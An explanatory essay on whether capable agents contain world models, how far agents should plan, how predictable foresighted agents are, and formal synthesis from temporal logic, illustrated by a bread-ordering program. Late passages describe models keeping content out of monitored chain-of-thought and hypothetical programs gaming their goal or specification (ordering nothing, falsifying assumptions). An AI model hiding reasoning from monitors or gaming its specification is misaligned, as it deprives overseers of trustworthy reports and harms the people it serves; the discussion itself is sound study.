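Richens and colleagues' theorem is about an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and makes no random choices. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, as measured by a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

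Given all this, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities by setting the agent goals and watching what it does first. Suppose that when 12 loaves are left and the program orders 28, the shop sells out the next day with probability 0.3, a figure the observer doesn't know. He tells the program to return to this situation and place this order 100 times, and gives it a choice of two goals: the shop sells out at most r times, or more than r times. The program's first action commits it to one of them. The observer repeats this for different values of r. If r is 10, a competent program chooses "more than 10", since about 30 sell-outs are likely. If r is 60, it chooses "at most 60". A perfect program switches at r = 30, so the observer estimates the probability at 30/100. A slightly worse program may switch a little early or late, because near 30 the two goals are about equally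 likely to be met and the wrong choice barely lowers its chance of success.

Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the recovered one, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Depth affects this limit more than reliability does, since raising the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 at depth 100 only raises the limit from 0.07 to 0.09. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The limit is less informative for rare events. If the baker fails to deliver one day in a thousand, the formula at depth 100 allows an error nearly five times that probability.

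At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and so gives no limit. A second theorem shows that a myopic agent, which pursues only what happens immediately after its next action, can be optimal without its choices revealing any transition probability. To get bread tomorrow, for example, the program needs to know only which of two bakeries is more likely to deliver. It will choose the first bakery whether the chances are 90% and 50% or 20% and 10%. The longer goals do reveal probabilities because they make the agent compare a probability with a number that the observer picks, such as 30 in 100, instead of with another unknown probability.

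Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a model, but Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show the agent uses that information to plan. An enormous table that listed the right first action for every goal would pass the test without predicting anything. The shop also breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The rival across the road keeps learning, so the probabilities change. The program cannot observe the customers who went home without bread. And if the shop goes bankrupt, no order the program places will restore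 an earlier state.

### Replies from 2026

Two papers drop the assumptions that the agent observes everything and never chooses at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of test goals, and finds that it then needs a certain kind of memory as well as a model. If a sell-out is more likely when 12 loaves follow an empty shelf than when they follow a normal day, a program that can't tell these histories apart will lose some bets on tomorrow. But as Nayebi stresses, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. An observer can infer from the program's choices how likely a sell-out is if it orders 28, but generally not whether ordering 38 would have prevented yesterday's sell-out.

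*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that see only part of the state, provided the goals refer to the actual state of the world. An agent may then achieve a goal without observing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need a model of the world behind its observations. For example, a program graded on its stock readings need not track how many customers it turned away, unless that affects later readings. The proof also relies on goals without deadlines. Its ideal agent makes one informed choice and then moves at random until the right things happen. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, which is a serious gap for the shop because its bread goes stale.

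Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if a suboptimal agent acts only on the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it fails more often. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth, and it doesn't cover agents that use memory. But it suggests that real agents have accurate models only of the parts of the world they handle well. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test's practical drawback is that whoever runs it must already know the true probability,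 or have a good estimate from a simulator or past records.

An agent can also have a good model and make little use of it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, a paper from January 2026, describes tests in which AI models could try out actions in a world model before taking them. Most rarely did. On tasks that required action, access to the world model made most of them perform worse on average, with OpenAI's GPT-5 family as the exception. On questions about images, it made almost no difference. The Llama models used the world model most often and gained little. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. Winfield's robot never had to decide whether to look ahead, because its designers made simulation part of every choice.

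## How far ahead should an agent plan, and when should it think again?

If an agent could foresee every circumstance, it could work out all its actions before it started. Rovatsos calls this a lifelong plan and thinks it unrealistic for most real tasks. In the shop, such a plan becomes unmanageable within days. Suppose the program considers only three possible orders each evening and four levels of demand for the next day. That makes 12 branches after one day, 144 after two and about 36 million (12⁷) after a week.

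A planner can save work by merging branches that leave the same number of loaves on the shelf. But this is safe only if nothing else about the past matters, and the rival shop may have learned different things in two weeks that both end with 12 loaves. Merging also doesn't help with events the planner left out of the tree, like a fire at the bakery. Rovatsos gives the example of Alice, whose car breaks down at York on her way from London to Edinburgh. She could have planned for this before she left, but trying to plan for every such problem would take her back to lifelong planning. It makes more sense for her to call a garage when the car breaks down and then continue.

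### Planning to a horizon

The usual solution is to plan a short way ahead, act, and plan again. Each evening the program reads the shelf. It uses its model to predict the results of different sequences of orders over the next H days, where H is the horizon, and picks the sequence with the best predicted total. Then it places only the first order. The next evening it reads the shelf again and makes a new H-day plan. With a horizon of two days, it examines 144 branches a night, or about a thousand a week.

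A short planning horizon can reduce the shop's earnings. Suppose a loaf costs £1 and sells for £2, customers want 40 a day, and the baker stops delivering for a week to any shop that orders fewer than 20 loaves. After a wet Tuesday, 35 loaves remain. A program that plans one day ahead would order 5, because Wednesday then brings in £75 after paying the baker, compared with £60 if it orders 20 and has 15 left over. But the baker then stops delivering, so the shop has no bread to sell on Thursday and its total for the two days is still £75. If it orders 20 for Wednesday, it needs only 25 more for Thursday, and the total is £115. A program that plans two days ahead would therefore order 20. Replanning on Wednesday evening would be too late, because the baker would already have stopped delivering.

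Instead of looking further ahead, an agent can judge how good its situation would be at the end of its plan. A chess program, for example, may look only four moves ahead but evaluate the resulting positions. The ordering program could likewise put a value on leftover loaves and on keeping the baker's deliveries, but only if its designer knew that these mattered.

### The cost of thinking

Planning takes time, so an agent also has to choose how much to plan. In another of Rovatsos's examples, Alice wants a cheap meal on the motorway and compares restaurants on her phone. Each comparison takes time worth £1 to her. She expects the first to save her £5, the second £2, the third £1, the fourth 50p and the fifth 10p. One comparison leaves her £4 better off, and two leave her £5 better off. A third would add nothing and a fourth would reduce her gain to £4.50, so she can stop after two.

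*The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) traces research on such limits to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the early 1950s. Simon argued that people and other organisms "satisfice", or settle for something good enough, rather than optimize. If Alice did this, she might stop at the first restaurant that offered a meal for under £12, without estimating what another search would save. Her actual calculation is closer to what I. J. Good called type II rationality, getting the best expected result after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses.

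Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a procedure for metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The agent always has a default action ready. For each computation it could do first, it estimates

value of computing = expected improvement in the action − cost of the time

Russell and Wefald's agent does the computation with the highest value, or takes the default action if no computation has a positive value. Estimating the value of every possible series of computations would take too long, so the agent evaluates each computation on its own, as if it had to act straight afterwards. This shortcut can go wrong. If Alice expected to save 50p from the first comparison, less than the time it took was worth, and £5 from the second, she would never start.

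The restaurants Alice is comparing stay where they are while she decides, but Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from.

### Commitment and Tileworld

An agent can limit deliberation by committing to a plan. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about the world, desires it might pursue, and intentions, which are the goals it has committed to. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes how such an agent runs. The agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it reconsiders, it generates options, chooses among them and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Either way, it then carries out the next action in its plan and repeats the loop.

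Reconsidering a plan is worthwhile only if it changes the agent's intentions, and the agent can't know for certain beforehand whether it will. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, as an ordering program would if it planned the week on Sunday and followed that plan until Saturday. A "cautious" agent reconsiders at every opportunity, so a cautious ordering program might plan again after every sale.

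Researchers compared bold and cautious agents in Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) created for such experiments and described in *Introducing The Tileworld*. A robot carries tiles across a grid to fill holes, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested both kinds of agent in a simplified version with several types of environment, and showed that commitment could be an effective strategy.

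Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, replicated this result in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack tested each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, numbered from 1 to 60, 51 times. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to consider every change it noticed. More committed agents generally did better. The difference between the most and least committed agents was clearest at a rate of 20 and was not statistically significant at 1 or 60.

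Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world there is usually time to think, so an agent gains little by committing to a plan. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think, but it also loses more when an old plan makes it miss a good opportunity. At the highest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Earlier designers had fixed how bold an agent would be before it ran. Schut and Wooldridge instead built an adaptive agent that used Russell and Wefald's method to choose when to reconsider. In their version of Tileworld, the agent scored by reaching holes on a grid 20 squares wide. It kept going if

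distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

and otherwise it reconsidered. If the average distance is 9 and three new holes have probably appeared since it last deliberated, it carries on towards a hole two squares away but reconsiders if the hole is five squares away.

When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80, and lost to it above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent suffered most, while the adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold one with far fewer moves. However, the experimenters told the adaptive agent how often holes appeared, an advantage that an agent in a real shop would lack.

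Boldness helps even when planning takes no time, which is surprising. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it makes intuitive sense to keep a plan if little is likely to change. Another possible reason is that the cautious agent kept switching between holes, much as Winfield's robot switched between two other robots in danger.

### Rules and well-arranged surroundings

Some agents do well without making plans while they run. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes programs that consist of an ordered list of conditions and actions. The agent continuously checks the list from the top and performs the action beside the first condition that is true. For a robot that has to pick up a bar, the list is:

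1. Holding the bar: do nothing.
2. At the bar's centre and facing it: grab.
3. On the line through the bar's centre, at right angles to the bar, and facing it: move forward.
4. On that line: turn.
5. Facing a suitable part of that line: move forward.
6. Otherwise: turn.

Each action normally makes a condition higher up the list true. The robot doesn't need a new plan if somebody moves the bar during its approach, because rule 3 stops applying and the robot starts turning under a lower rule. It also doesn't need one if somebody puts it down right in front of the bar, because it grabs the bar straight away.

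The programmer supplies most of the foresight here, writing the list by working backwards from the goal. Nilsson shows that such a program always reaches its goal if the list covers every situation, each action leads to a higher condition, and there are no errors in sensing or execution. Occasional errors only delay it. He recommends the method only where events are slow compared with the time needed to check the conditions. Such a program would also have trouble with the baker's rule about small orders, unless the programmer had thought of it.

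An agent's surroundings can save it planning too. Agre and Horswill point out in *Lifeworld Analysis* that shoppers don't have to remember where each grocery store keeps its butter, because it is always in the dairy section. Cooks with enough bowls rarely need to schedule their use, and a screwdriver can be reused as soon as it has turned a screw. Hospitals routinely disinfect surfaces and sterilize instruments instead of working out which ones carry germs. Simon had similarly argued that organizations thrive despite their members' limited reasoning because they divide up the work and supply fixed procedures.

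This explains well why much everyday activity needs so little deliberation. But other people have to maintain these arrangements. If the baker always delivers by six, the ordering program can do without a plan for late bread, but it will be badly prepared the first morning he is late.

### Agents that simulate themselves

Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, combine ready-made rules with looking ahead. Their agent has to cross a grid, and its developer has programmed it to always prefer the step that brings it closest to its destination. This works until the agent meets a wall. It then steps right, finds that the best next step is left, and goes back and forth forever.

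To avoid getting stuck, the agent runs a clone of itself in a simulator. The clone follows the developer's preferences, so it takes one action at each step and the simulation doesn't branch. If the clone returns to a square it has already visited, the agent would get stuck by following those preferences. It then searches through the less preferred actions for a way to reach a square from which its usual preferences will work again. The clone cannot look ahead, which prevents an endless series of clones simulating clones.

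The agent got past all three kinds of wall that Hübner and colleagues tried. With a straight wall, changing course as early as possible produced a 15-move route but required examining 8,414 states. Changing course as late as possible produced a 19-move route but required examining only 2,578 states.

In a second experiment, walls appeared and disappeared at random. The agent simulated the most likely result of each action, multiplied the probabilities of these results, and stopped when the product fell below a required certainty. It therefore planned further ahead when the world was more predictable. If each step is 98% certain, for example, a requirement of 90% allows five steps and a requirement of 30% allows 59.

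With the certainty requirement at 90%, the agent did worst when a wall changed about once every ten cycles. It spent so long searching that it crossed before the deadline in only 30% of runs. When walls changed in more than half of the cycles, it was seldom certain enough to search, so it often moved at random. It still usually got across because the walls in its way tended to disappear. Hübner and colleagues suggest a requirement of about 30% for the slower world and 90% for a very fast one.

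This largely fits the Tileworld results. As the world sped up, Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent reconsidered more often, and Hübner and colleagues found that looking far ahead became less useful. Both results favour short plans and frequent revision in a fast-changing world. But random movement is a good fallback only where mistakes do little harm. A shop that ordered bread at random, for example, would soon run out of money.

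### How often language-model agents should replan

ReAct, a common way of prompting language-model agents, has the model reason before every action, which makes it a cautious agent. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that planned at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. The model played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, and searched for a route through a partly visible network. In both tasks, planning at an intermediate frequency worked best.

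Time pressure can't explain this, because both environments waited for the model. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning makes an agent backtrack and switch between subgoals. They represent this cost as

cost of instability = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. On this account, replanning often does little harm if the plans are good. They did not measure the cost directly, though they used backtracking in the network task as a rough indicator. They also trained a smaller model to choose when to plan, and it did better than a similarly trained model that never planned.

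Most such agents learn in environments that pause while they reason. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested a small language model on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one by one. When the game's update interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, an agent trained on games that paused lost at least 97% of its reward. An agent trained in real time lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new kind. Even at the fastest speed, it did at least as well as an agent that acted without reasoning.

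An agent can also run two processes at once. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), one process plans continuously while a faster one chooses an action near the end of each time step. Giving the fast process more time makes the agent more adaptable but leaves it less of the planner's reasoning to use. Schneider and colleagues tested a two-process agent, which coped better with speed than the agent trained in games that wait for each move, but did much worse than their own agent. The two-process agent was built on a model that had also learned in games that wait, so the comparison is better evidence about training than about using two processes.

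Schneider and colleagues tested the three parts of their own method by adding them one at a time in Snake. At the fastest speed, training in real time raised the average reward on practised tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Then showing the model each new position while it was still reasoning raised the reward only to 0.60, though this helped much more at slower speeds. Finally, starting with a slow game and gradually speeding it up raised the reward to 0.85.

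## Does an agent's foresight make it harder for people to foresee what it does?

Rovatsos thinks an agent's foresight makes its behavior harder for people to foresee. He suspects that nobody can avoid this, because people want systems with foresight for the very situations they can't foresee themselves. His thesis is convincing for an agent's individual moves, but much less so for results, which can become easier to predict when an agent looks ahead.

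### What the designer stops specifying

A program that orders 40 loaves every evening, whatever happens, has no foresight, and its owner has specified everything it will do. Rovatsos's argument depends on what designers leave unspecified when they use search, planning or learning instead.

In search, the designer supplies the possible states, the moves between them and a test for the goal. To find a route from London to Edinburgh, for example, the program needs a list of which cities are neighbours. The designer no longer specifies the route, but in principle she could still work it out, as long as she knows everything about the program and nothing that happens during the run affects it. In practice nobody can follow a search through a huge number of states, which is often why people write such programs.

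In planning, the designer describes each kind of action by its preconditions and effects rather than listing the states. Driving from A to B requires the car and driver to be at A, and afterwards both are at B. The planner combines these descriptions into sequences that can run to thousands of actions and may pass through situations the designer never thought about. Her descriptions also leave things out. The driving example omits the precondition that lightning doesn't strike the car and the side effect that the trip uses fuel. AI researchers call the impossibility of listing every precondition the qualification problem, and the impossibility of listing every side effect the ramification problem. A planner has only the designer's account of cause and effect, so Rovatsos considers it exactly as foresighted as she was.

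With machine learning, the designer no longer writes that account. She chooses the data, the amount of training and the measure of error, and the algorithm produces a model. Rovatsos imagines a program that learns from four of Alice's journeys, two good and two bad. Both good journeys pass through York, so the program might conclude that Alice likes any journey through York. Both bad ones include the stretch from Edinburgh to Glasgow, so it might instead conclude that she dislikes that stretch. Either rule fits all four journeys, but they give opposite predictions for a trip from York to Glasgow via Edinburgh. If the program is a neural network, its designer can't easily tell from the numbers inside it which rule it has learned. The program could behave as the designer expects for months before such a trip comes up.

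Rovatsos warns that it could be dangerous for designers to trust a system's reasoning just because they trust its model of the world. Winfield's robot correctly predicted that two other robots were about to fall into a hole, but it still dithered between them. Similarly, if the shop's owner checked her program's forecasts against a year of sales and found them excellent, she would know that it can predict when the shelf will be empty by noon, but she still wouldn't know how it will respond.

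### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenges the thesis that foresight makes an agent harder to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. For that, he needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there.

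A reader replied that there was nothing strange about this, because thermostats work the same way. If somebody sets one to 20°C, people can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since the thermostat switches it on and off to offset changes in the weather and in how many people are in the room.

In the shop, too, foresight makes the program's orders harder to predict but their results easier to predict. Suppose customers want 30 loaves on a wet day and 50 on a sunny one. If the program always orders 40, anyone can predict next month's orders, but the number of loaves left over will vary with the weather. If the program forecasts demand well, the owner can't predict its orders without a forecast of her own, but she can predict that few loaves will be left over and few customers will go home without bread.

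Chess shows that people can know what an agent is trying to achieve without being able to predict its individual actions. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore could not predict its exact moves unaided, although they knew that it would try to win. Yampolskiy (2019) similarly argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

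One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long to be useful in a game. A second computer running the same program could do it in time. The principle limits what people can predict in their heads, but it doesn't make the moves unpredictable to every observer.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that an observer can know more about an agent than its probable moves. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your estimates. You have identical expectations about each player's next move but very different ones about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas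 the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* says that Move 37, which the program played in the second game, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game, in which Lee played an equally improbable move. Someone who bet on AlphaGo before every game would have won four of the five bets without foreseeing any of its moves.

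### What an observer has to know

*Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's reply. From the physical stance, an observer traces the electrical changes inside the computer, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, she follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires, and works out the most rational move given its goals, the rules and its information. Dennett didn't think it mattered whether the computer really has beliefs, because the prediction is the same either way.

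This works well when one action is obviously best. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go. In a difficult chess position, the observer may be unable to find the best move. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by predicting only who wins, but the observer still needs to know the agent's goal and roughly how competent it is, and have some idea of the actions open to it.

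An agent's competence is easy to misjudge. Everybody knew that AlphaGo was built to win and knew which moves the rules allowed, but many experts had thought that a program strong enough to do it was still a decade away. An agent's available actions are also much harder to list in a shop than in Go. If the owner doesn't realize that her program can change prices at the till, she won't expect it to clear the shelf by selling the last ten loaves for a penny each.

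A mistake about an agent's goal can do the most damage to people's predictions. Suppose a shop owner is tired of throwing bread away and tells a new program to minimize the number of loaves left at closing time. She assumes it will also try to serve her customers. She knows that it forecasts demand very well, so she predicts orders of about 40 loaves, with one or two left over. The program orders nothing, because a shop with no bread to sell will have none left at closing time, which is the best possible result by the measure she gave it. Her prediction was worse because she was right about the program's competence. A clumsy program that only trimmed its orders by a loaf or two would have kept the shop stocked for weeks.

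### Measuring predictability

These examples use "predictable" loosely. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, define it in terms of validity indicators, which are measurable outcomes such as performance or safety. Let vₜ₊ₖ be the value of an indicator k steps from now and hₜ the history so far. A predictor p̂ gives each possible value a probability, and a function S penalizes it for being wrong. Unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a given family F can achieve:

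Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(vₜ₊ₖ | hₜ), vₜ₊ₖ ) ]

The family F contains only predictors that the observer can use, given limits on data, time or computing power. Suppose the shop sells out on 30% of days, and the penalty S is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise. An observer who can't tell the days apart does best by always forecasting 30%. Her penalty is 0.49 on sell-out days and 0.09 on the others, an average of 0.21. If the sell-outs turn out to fall exactly on weekends and bank holidays, an observer with a calendar can reduce the penalty to zero, so the same shop is more predictable with a calendar than without one.

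On this definition, a system is perfectly predictable if it always gives the best possible result or always gives the worst. The program that orders nothing would score zero once the owner had understood it. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a balance between good results and predictable ones. They imagine six self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One does worse as roads become more winding, another as fog thickens, and two fail in no simple pattern. The first two are more useful than the last two because their passengers can tell when not to use them. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which people can expect a system to work.

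Observers don't have to predict "full behavioural traces". This is a sensible choice, but it means an observer can score very well and still not know much of what an agent does. For the shop, the result is how much bread remains at closing time and how many customers went without. The trajectory is the whole sequence of readings, orders and messages that led there. Side effects are changes nobody mentioned in the goal, such as a new account with a second bakery, or a baker hiring an assistant because the orders have grown.

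Foresight tends to make results easier to predict and trajectories harder, but its effect on the predictability of side effects is less clear. Yudkowsky's passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether his friend will drive through a red light, because wanting to catch a flight is compatible with either. An observer can sometimes guess the means, since many different goals require the same ones. For example, almost anything the program might do for the shop requires money in the account. She can also turn a side effect into an indicator, such as the number of new accounts, and try to predict it. But she has to think of the side effect first, so she faces the same ramification problem as the planner's designer.

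### Looking inside

Rovatsos says people can anticipate what an AI system will do by proving things about it mathematically, observing it in simulation or in use, or inspecting the models and plans inside it. Proofs depend on assumptions about the world, observation depends on the future resembling the past, and inspection depends on people understanding what they find. He is most hopeful about systems that represent their knowledge in a readable form. He also points out that people can question and correct an AI system while it runs, which they can't do with most other machines, so predicting the system involves predicting how people will treat it.

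He suggests that belief-desire-intention agents may be easier to inspect than most, because a programmer can write their plans out in advance. A small plan library for the shop might contain three entries:

- If it is evening and fewer than 40 loaves are left, order enough to make 40.
- If the baker refuses the order, try again at six in the morning.
- If he refuses twice, send the owner a message.

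The owner can read the plan library before the agent runs. She will notice that no plan covers a Monday when the bakery is closed. If the agent can only use plans from the library, she can be certain that it will never order from a second bakery, since no entry does so. She still can't tell which plans it will use next week, because that depends on the baker, and in a library of several hundred plans, some might interact in ways she would miss. If the agent can also invent plans, she can infer much less from a missing entry.

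Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be easier to read than a plan library. It may also expose a mistake about the goal. If a program meant to reduce a shop's leftover bread writes that ordering nothing would guarantee an empty shelf, the owner can step in before the shop runs out. She couldn't learn this from the probabilities that an observer can recover from an agent's choices, because they don't show what the agent is trying to achieve.

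A language model's written reasoning appears only during the run and covers only the situation at hand. It is also less closely tied to what the agent does than a plan library is. An agent with a plan library carries out the plans in it, so a plan to order 28 loaves produces an order for 28 unless something malfunctions. A language model produces both its reasoning and its order as output. The reasoning can influence the order, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it continues, but nothing guarantees that the two will match. Zhou and colleagues note that language models can mimic human explanations without giving the actual ones.

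Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers invest in reading a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They considered this method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile.

Recent evidence supports the warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organization, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor these models were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without writing down any steps. They are also better at keeping specific things out of their written reasoning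 when told to, though this is still difficult for them over very long stretches of text. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

So the shop's owner should still take a worrying passage in the program's reasoning seriously. But she can't conclude that the program won't order from a second bakery just because its reasoning never mentions one. She could rule that out if its plan library had no entry for ordering from a second bakery.

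## What can be proved about an agent before it runs?

A plan library lets the shop's owner rule out some orders without knowing what will happen next week. A proof extends this kind of reasoning to every possible run of a system. But it requires an exact statement of what the system must do, and usually some assumptions about its surroundings. Both are harder to write for an agent that creates its own plans.

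### Safety and liveness

An agent may never finish, so its specification has to describe runs that go on forever. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) uses linear temporal logic (LTL), in which each formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps. G p means p is true at every step from now on, F p means p is true now or at some later step, and X p means p is true at the next step.

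A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The owner's rule about the stop button is an example:

G(stopped → ¬order)

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. She might also demand that whenever the shelf is low, the program sooner or later orders bread:

G(low → F order)

A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps. For example, if a program must eventually reorder stock when a shelf is low, leaving the shelf low for a month does not break the rule, because the program may order tomorrow.

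The owner needs both rules, since a program that never orders anything obeys the first one perfectly. She probably also wants a deadline. As Ostroff (1994), in *Specifying and Verifying Real-Time Reactive Systems in TTM/RTTL*, points out, ordinary temporal logic can demand only that an event occur "eventually", while many systems depend on the actual times at which things happen. If the program must order tonight or tomorrow night, the rule becomes

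G(low → (order ∨ X order))

This is a safety property, because a second night without an order is a definite breach. Ostroff's tools were built for such timing rules, and one of the tools showed that a planned delay in the shutdown procedure for the Candu nuclear reactor did not meet its requirements.

### Design as a game

Bloem and colleagues treat the question of whether any program could meet a specification as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input and the system then chooses an output. The game never ends, and the system wins if the whole run satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Synthesis means finding such a strategy and turning it into a program.

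Treating the weather as an opponent removes the need to estimate probabilities, because a program that wins against the worst possible weather also wins against ordinary weather. The drawback is that this rules out programs that would fail only once in a thousand years.

Suppose that each evening the program learns whether the shop was busy that day, x, and outputs a forecast for the next day, y. The owner wants every forecast to be right, so today's output must equal tomorrow's input:

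G(y ↔ X x)

A specification might require a program to forecast correctly each day whether a shop will be busy the next day. Some runs satisfy this, such as one in which the shop is busy every day and the program always forecasts a busy day. But no program can guarantee it, because the environment can always make the next day the opposite of the forecast. More computing power would not help, because the program must make its forecast before the input arrives. According to Bloem and colleagues, two early attempts to build programs from temporal logic checked only whether some run satisfied the specification, and did not account for the environment determining part of the run.

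Swapping x and y gives G(x ↔ X y), which requires tomorrow's output to equal today's input. A program can easily guarantee this by storing each input for a day, much like the latch that Goldin and colleagues used in their proof about memory.

An assumption about the environment can make the forecasting rule realizable too. Suppose busy and quiet days strictly alternate. The specification is then

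G(x ↔ ¬X x) → G(y ↔ X x)

Suppose a program must forecast whether tomorrow will be busy or quiet, and its specification assumes that busy and quiet days alternate. The program can meet the specification by always forecasting the opposite of today. However, the specification only requires correct forecasts if the assumption is true for the whole run. Two busy days in a row make the assumption false, so every later forecast could be wrong and the program would still have met its specification.

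A program might meet its specification by making the assumption false. Suppose the owner asks for a program that never lets the shelf run empty, on the assumption that the baker delivers every day. As before, the baker stops delivering for a week to any shop that orders fewer than 20 loaves. The program could order five loaves, lose its deliveries and leave the shelf empty, and it would still meet the specification. The owner should instead assume that the baker delivers unless the shop has recently placed a small order, but she can write that assumption only if she knows about his rule.

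### The cost of synthesis

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a method for synthesizing a program from an LTL specification, with the environment as an adversary. The method first translates the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that checks a run step by step. This automaton can guess how the run will continue, for example that the shelf will never be low again. A program that has to act tonight can't rely on such a guess, so a further translation produces an automaton that tracks all the possible guesses at once.

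Each translation can make the automaton exponentially larger, so the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) steps is about 4 billion when n is 5 and a 309-digit number when n is 10. Bloem and colleagues recall that this result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable and discouraged many people from trying it on any sizeable system.

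They avoided much of the cost by restricting what designers can ask for. Their class of specifications, GR(1), has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p means that p is true again and again without end. In the shop, the specification might be that if the baker keeps accepting orders and the ordering page keeps working, then the shelf keeps getting refilled and the bills keep getting paid. Rules about single steps, like the ban on orders while the program is stopped, go into the description of each player's legal moves. For a game with m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the effort grows in proportion to mnN². With two assumptions, two guarantees and 1,000 states, that is about 4 million steps, each of which can handle a whole set of states at once.

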